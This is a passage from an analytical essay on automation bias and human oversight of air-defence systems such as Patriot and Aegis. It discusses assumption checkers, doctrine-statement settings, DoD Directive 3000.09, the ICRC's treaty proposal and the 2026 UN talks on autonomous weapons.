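
where the sums cover all past runs.

Checking a classifier's assumptions differs from reading its confidence score. A classifier normally calculates its confidence as though its assumptions were true, so it can report its highest confidence when it is badly wrong. The Soviet warning computer, for example, gave its false alarm the highest reliability rating.

Here is how the method might work for an invented air-defence aid that labels anti-radiation missiles. Outputs run from 0, where the assumption fails completely, to 1, where it holds.

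| Design assumption | What the checker does | Output on one night |
|---|---|---|
| Few friendly jets dive towards the battery | Counts recent tracks that dived and then landed at the nearby base | 0.2 |
| Friendly aircraft answer IFF | Queries aircraft that other evidence has already identified | 0.6 |
| The data link carries friendly positions | Compares messages received with the number expected | 0.3 |
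| Each track is a real object | Looks for the same track on a different kind of sensor | 0.9 |
| Enemy aircraft able to carry the missile are flying | Reads the latest headquarters report and notes its age | 0.1 |

Suppose that in earlier exercises the aid's missile labels were right 38 times out of 40 when all five outputs were above 0.8, but 12 times out of 40 when the outputs were like those in the table. The screen could then show beside the missile symbol that such labels have been right about 30% of the time in these conditions, instead of 95%.

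The crew would get this warning before the track appeared, because the checkers would have been counting landings for hours, which an operator with 50 seconds can't do. Learning from past runs can also reveal combinations of conditions, such as the Tornado's silent IFF set and its dive. A checklist that treated each condition separately might have shown these as two minor cautions.

The method would be harder to apply to air defence than to a robot, which can bump into walls until it has a good record of its failures. An army can't cause shootdowns to build such a record, so most of the data would have to come from simulations and exercises, whose designers decide which failures occur. In the Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software, staff rewrote events because the soldiers were poorly trained, so data from such a test could make the aid look better than it was.

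Checkers can fail too. On the Gettysburg, a checker that relied on the ship's own record of friendly aircraft might have used the same faulty software as the IFF display. The checker would need a separate source of information, or at least a way to report that it could not make the check.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether a robot could predict its own success at navigation. It is harder to determine whether such predictions would help a person supervising a weapon make better decisions. The operator might ignore them, or relax too much when they are all high.

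### Assumptions that nobody listed

If an assumption is missing from the list, no checker tests it, and the display doesn't change when it fails. The prediction may even be high, because every listed assumption still holds and past runs with the same outputs went well. An operator who had learned to trust the display would then be more confident in a wrong label than an operator with no display.

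Designers are most likely to leave out the assumptions they don't notice they are making. The flight-planning researchers were experts looking for this kind of problem, yet they missed it in their first case. Oko's designers had chosen a viewing angle to deal with reflected sunlight, so they might not have listed sunlight as something to monitor.

The method can sometimes reveal that an assumption is missing from the list. If the aid predicts that 95% of its labels are right, about one label in 20 should turn out wrong. Five or more wrong labels in 20 would happen by chance less than once in 300 batches, so operators should then suspect an unlisted assumption. They can count errors without firing, because every jet that lands after being labelled a missile is a recorded error. Patriot units in 2003 saw hundreds of false missile tracks, and an organised count might have warned them that the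 labels were failing more often than anyone had planned for. But this only works if enough errors occur before one kills someone.

Engineers can also look for the unexpected without a list by using out-of-distribution detection, which compares a new input with a system's training data and flags it if it looks too different. Such a detector could help with a new type of drone whose radar echo resembles nothing in the training data.

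*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., 2025) argues that many popular methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have a basic flaw. They rely on a classifier's uncertainty or the features it has learned. But a classifier trained to separate cats from dogs learns only what distinguishes them, so it may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the picture contains the right features. High uncertainty is also a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar, since an ordinary picture can be hard to classify.

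Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might have missed the Tornado, because the jet's track fitted the broad missile profile. The system was unsuited to the setting, and to detect that, a detector would have had to compare the whole night's traffic with the traffic the system's designers expected. It would then be doing much the same job as the checkers, and somebody would still have to decide what to compare.

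Flags also have the same base-rate problem as the missile labels. If the aid is unsuited to only a few tracks, most flags from even a good detector may be false alarms, and crews may stop looking at them. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which teams that monitor computer networks received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false alarms. An unfamiliar track might also be a real attack with a new weapon, so a crew could not safely treat the flag as a reason to hold fire.

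Conklin and colleagues try to limit the load of alerts on a submarine's crew by estimating how busy the crew is from data such as depth, nearby contacts and recent manoeuvres. Their system would hold back low-value alerts when the crew was busy and lower the threshold for alerting when an intrusion was more likely. They describe their central idea, that such data can predict when people will review alerts badly, as "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

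Neither this proposal nor the paper by Li and colleagues tests whether operators make better decisions when a machine warns them that a problem is outside its competence. The third flight-planning case would suit such a test. Half of the pilots could receive the eastern route as before, and the other half could receive the same route with a warning that the planner had not accounted for uncertainty in the forecast. With ten pilots in each group, though, the test would detect only a very large effect.

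## Limits and settings fixed before an engagement

A crew with 50 seconds can't check whether its system suits the place it is in, but a commander with a day often can, by reading test reports, looking up airline routes and calling neighbouring units. The commander can then restrict what the system may do there. Some of these limits keep working even when nobody at the console is paying attention, but someone has to choose them before knowing what will happen.

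### Doctrine statements for a strait with airliners

On Aegis ships, crews can enter such limits as doctrine statements, which are if-then rules for the computer. The "if" part describes a track by features such as position, speed, course and IFF reply, and the "then" part sets what the system does with any track that fits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a comparison of Army and Navy practice written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists five kinds of doctrine statement.

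Suppose a cruiser must pass through a strait in two hours. An airport lies on one shore, an airway crosses the water, and the captain expects low-flying anti-ship missiles from the other shore. The table lists what each kind of statement does and an invented setting for this transit, with distances in nautical miles.

| Statement | What the system does | Setting in the strait |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Queries tracks in a chosen area | All tracks within 40 miles |
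| Identification | Labels tracks | "Hostile" if below 200 feet, faster than 450 knots, heading for the ship and not replying as a friend; otherwise "unknown" |
| Drop-track | Removes likely clutter, such as weather, from the display | Off |
| Auto SM | Picks out threats and notifies the crew, who fire by hand | Hostile tracks within 20 miles |
| Auto-Special | Fires unless a person stops it | Hostile tracks within 10 miles, for two hours only |

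An airliner at 6,000 feet is too high to count as hostile, and one that has just left the runway is too slow. A missile at 100 feet and 600 knots meets every condition. The system alerts the crew when the missile is 20 miles away. If they neither fire nor object within one minute, the system fires by itself.

The settings also have two visible weaknesses. An American jet flying low and fast towards the ship with a broken IFF set would look just like the missile. A slow attack drone would remain "unknown", so the crew would have to notice it themselves. The captain left drop-track off because a small drone can resemble clutter, and the crew can't question a track that has disappeared from the screen.

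Because the captain has written these conditions down, other people can find their weaknesses before the ship enters the strait. An air-wing officer who reads that the ship will fire at fast objects below 200 feet can make the design assumption true by ordering pilots to stay above 1,000 feet for those two hours. The planners of the Tornado's return route could have done something similar if they had known what the Patriot computer treated as a missile.

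These statements would not have saved Iran Air Flight 655. They would have stopped only the computer from firing at the airliner, and it was Captain Rogers who fired, after people told him it was an F-14. Protecting the airliner would have required a limit on the crew as well, such as a ban on engaging a climbing aircraft inside an airway unless it emitted a fighter's radar signals. An attacker who learned of the ban could get around it by climbing inside an airway with his radar off.

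A rule set in advance can also make matters worse. A standing order had labelled every aircraft from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone on the Vincennes looked at Flight 655.

### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and her co-authors use Aegis and Patriot to argue that organisations help create or prevent automation bias. They consider the systems very similar but find that the Army leaned towards trusting the machine and the Navy towards trusting people. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

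The known cases do not show that the Navy's Aegis crews shoot down the wrong aircraft less often than Patriot crews, which we would expect if this difference decided how often such mistakes happen. Patriot crews destroyed two friendly jets in 2003 and killed three people. One Aegis crew killed 290 people on Flight 655, and another, aboard the Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 a month after CSET published its comparison. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each service's crews tracked, so the rates cannot be compared.

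Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the Vincennes shootdown, emphasise the extreme stress on its crew, and conclude that neither approach is fail-safe. They also repeat the claim that Aegis had identified a civilian aircraft, but Admiral Crowe's account contradicts it. The Gettysburg fits their contrast even less well, because investigators criticised its crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, a failing they attribute to the Army.

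Some of the evidence cited for the Navy's scepticism comes from a training manual it issued in 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so the manual can't establish what that crew had learned. It warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises getting as many air units as possible to look at a silent contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following this advice could shoot down a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

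Differences in equipment may explain part of the apparent difference in culture between the Army and the Navy. In the CSET comparison, an Aegis crew can switch on automatic querying, labelling and clutter removal separately, while Patriot has a single automatic identification mode. Hawley also criticised Patriot's automatic engagement mode as nearly all-or-nothing. An Army commander who wanted the computer to label tracks everywhere except near a friendly air base may have had no setting that allowed this. The comparison is good evidence that two services can run similar machines in different ways, but not that the Navy's way leads to fewer shootdowns.

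### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012, sets American policy on advance limits. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whose design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must verify the hardware and software, test the weapons realistically, and establish training and procedures for them.

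These measures should give confidence that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

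In 2003, Patriot would have struggled to meet several of these requirements. A realistic test for Iraq would have included thousands of friendly jets. The improvised launcher safeguard was far from a clear procedure, because it turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. But the crew that destroyed the Tornado decided to fire, so the Army could have argued that the engagement met the requirement for human judgement.

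In annotations published by the Washington research institute CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre points out that the 2023 revision of the directive softened the testing requirement. The measures no longer have to "ensure" that a weapon meets these standards, only to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The new wording is more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in conditions nobody foresaw, but it also leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

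Even a realistic test can be less useful if it comes late. According to Hawley, the Pentagon usually leaves most serious evaluation until just before a formal milestone, when the design is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to change it. He calls this an "irreversible waterfall". If a late test shows that a system mislabels descending jets, the quickest remedy is to restrict where and how crews use it. That works only if the test results reach the people who write the settings, and before 2003 the results did not reach the Patriot crews.

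Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive this review for "urgent military need", and cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or mass attacks, a description that fits much of what Patriot and Aegis do.

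The directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so its requirements might not apply to a program that only recommends targets, as Maven did in Iran, even if planners approve nearly all of them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would cover programs that only recommend targets, but it would also bring a lot of ordinary intelligence software under weapons rules.

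### The revision due in 2026

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the directive had last been updated in January 2023. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to issue another update within 90 days and to review the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, although it could have issued one without releasing it.

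A yearly review would suit this problem well, because assumptions about drones or jamming can quickly go out of date. It is less clear whether the new version will leave time to check them. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that the revision could put American and allied forces at risk if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgement.

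The memorandum was part of a wider change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January the secretary had ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The article describes this as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. As Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains, one ban would cover weapons whose effects the operator can't predict, and the other would cover weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has since 2021 proposed limits on four things:

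- the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- how long the weapon operates;
- the area it covers and the scale of its use;
- the situations of use, for example only places without civilians.

It would also require that people can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

Limits on time and area reduce the risk from an automatic weapon even if nobody improves its software. About 1,000 airliners a week, or 143 a day, flew over the Gulf in 1988. If flights are evenly spread, about 12 would fly over the region during a two-hour passage. A weapon that fires automatically only during that passage, and covers only a tenth of the traffic, would expose about one airliner. If the weapon wrongly attacks one airliner in 1,000, leaving it on all the time across the whole region would lead to about one shootdown a week. With both limits, the chance of a shootdown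 during the passage would be about 1 in 840.

The limit on situations gives the most protection but also restricts automatic fire the most. A ban on automatic fire wherever civilians are present would rule out the Auto-Special setting in the strait, because the airway runs overhead. The ICRC offers that ban only as an example, so a treaty could instead allow automatic fire at sea-skimming missiles below the heights at which airliners cruise. Negotiators would then have to decide what height limit to set near runways, where airliners fly lower.

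### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. In June the ICRC (2026) urged states to use that year's review conference to start negotiating a new protocol. In a later working paper, the ICRC argued that a draft by the convention's group of government experts was already a sufficient basis for negotiations.

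The UN arms conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

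The delegates instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", and the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have to produce a text but any one party can still block a treaty at the end.

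A treaty might also miss most of the accidents that concern air-defence crews. The UN guidance that Jurist cites defines autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. But people decided to fire at the Tornado, at Flight 655 and at the Gettysburg's F/A-18, and Israeli officers approved the names from Lavender, even if they spent little time on it. Only the Patriot launch of April 2003 clearly resembles what the definition describes, and only if Hawley's account of it is right.

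### Settings that go out of date

Conditions can change after an officer has chosen the settings. On the Gettysburg, the rule to destroy anything not identified as friendly stayed in force after IFF and the data link became unreliable.

One remedy is to have each setting expire after a fixed time or when a specified condition is met. In the strait, automatic firing could lapse after two hours, or as soon as the ship's own helicopter failed to answer a test query. An unnoticed lapse is dangerous because the crew will expect the system to fire at the next missile. It would be safer to warn the crew shortly before a setting lapses and have the captain renew or cancel it, although that demands attention during a fight.

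Changing the settings to keep up with events is also risky, because one statement can depend on another. Suppose slow drones begin attacking the cruiser in the strait, and an officer removes the 450-knot minimum from the identification statement so that the system will label them hostile. The Auto-Special statement, which fires at hostile tracks, is unchanged but now covers an airliner that has just taken off towards the ship from a runway less than ten miles away. The change looks harmless to anyone who reads only the edited line. Ten statements make 45 pairs that could interact, so crews should run any change against recorded traffic before using it, if they have time.

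### Limits that leave a unit undefended

Tight limits can also get a crew killed, a risk the Air Force took when it withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire in April 2003. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force held the authority for any Patriot launch.

The strait example shows when human approval becomes too slow. If the crew has *T* seconds between the alert and the last useful moment to fire, and needs *a* seconds to approve each launch, it can deal with

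*n* = *T* / *a*

missiles that arrive together. With one minute and 15 seconds for each approval, it can handle four. If six arrive, two get past unless the system fires by itself or the ship has other defences. Alerting the crew from further away would not help much, because a missile 100 feet above the sea only comes over the horizon of a typical ship's radar at roughly 20 miles.

This is a good argument for allowing automatic fire, but only against objects that no friendly or civilian aircraft nearby resembles. A commander can set tight limits for anything that flies like an aircraft and loose ones for objects that skim the sea at 600 knots. This fails when a friendly jet flies like a missile, so someone still has to keep friendly jets out of that airspace.

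### A person at the console

Hawley objects to the human part of such rules. For about 20 years, he writes, systems like Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the requirement, and it had little effect on the systems' design or use. Officials and developers confidently reported that the systems met it, even if that meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

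The law Hawley cites for this requirement concerns defences that attack ballistic missiles early in their flight. Patriot does not do this, so the legal basis for applying the requirement to it is unclear. However, his description of what happened at the console does not depend on the law. He also doubts that better training would be enough, and no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work.

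The American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the ICRC's "meaningful human control" both allow for differences between a battery facing missiles and an analyst with a week to study a building. But an organisation can also claim to have met either standard by pointing to the person who pressed the button.

This objection applies less to limits on area, height and time, since they hold even if the operator is not paying attention. But an organisation can also fail to examine its settings, as the Army apparently did with Patriot's missile criteria in Iraq.

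A rule could instead require evidence that the human check works, from an exercise like the one suggested for the Gettysburg's repaired software. Examiners could mix 20 friendly jets, falsely labelled as missiles, in with the attacks. A crew that approved every recommendation, or refused every one, would fail. A perfect score would still leave some doubt, because a crew that shoots down an average of one mislabelled jet in eight would spare all 20 about 7% of the time.
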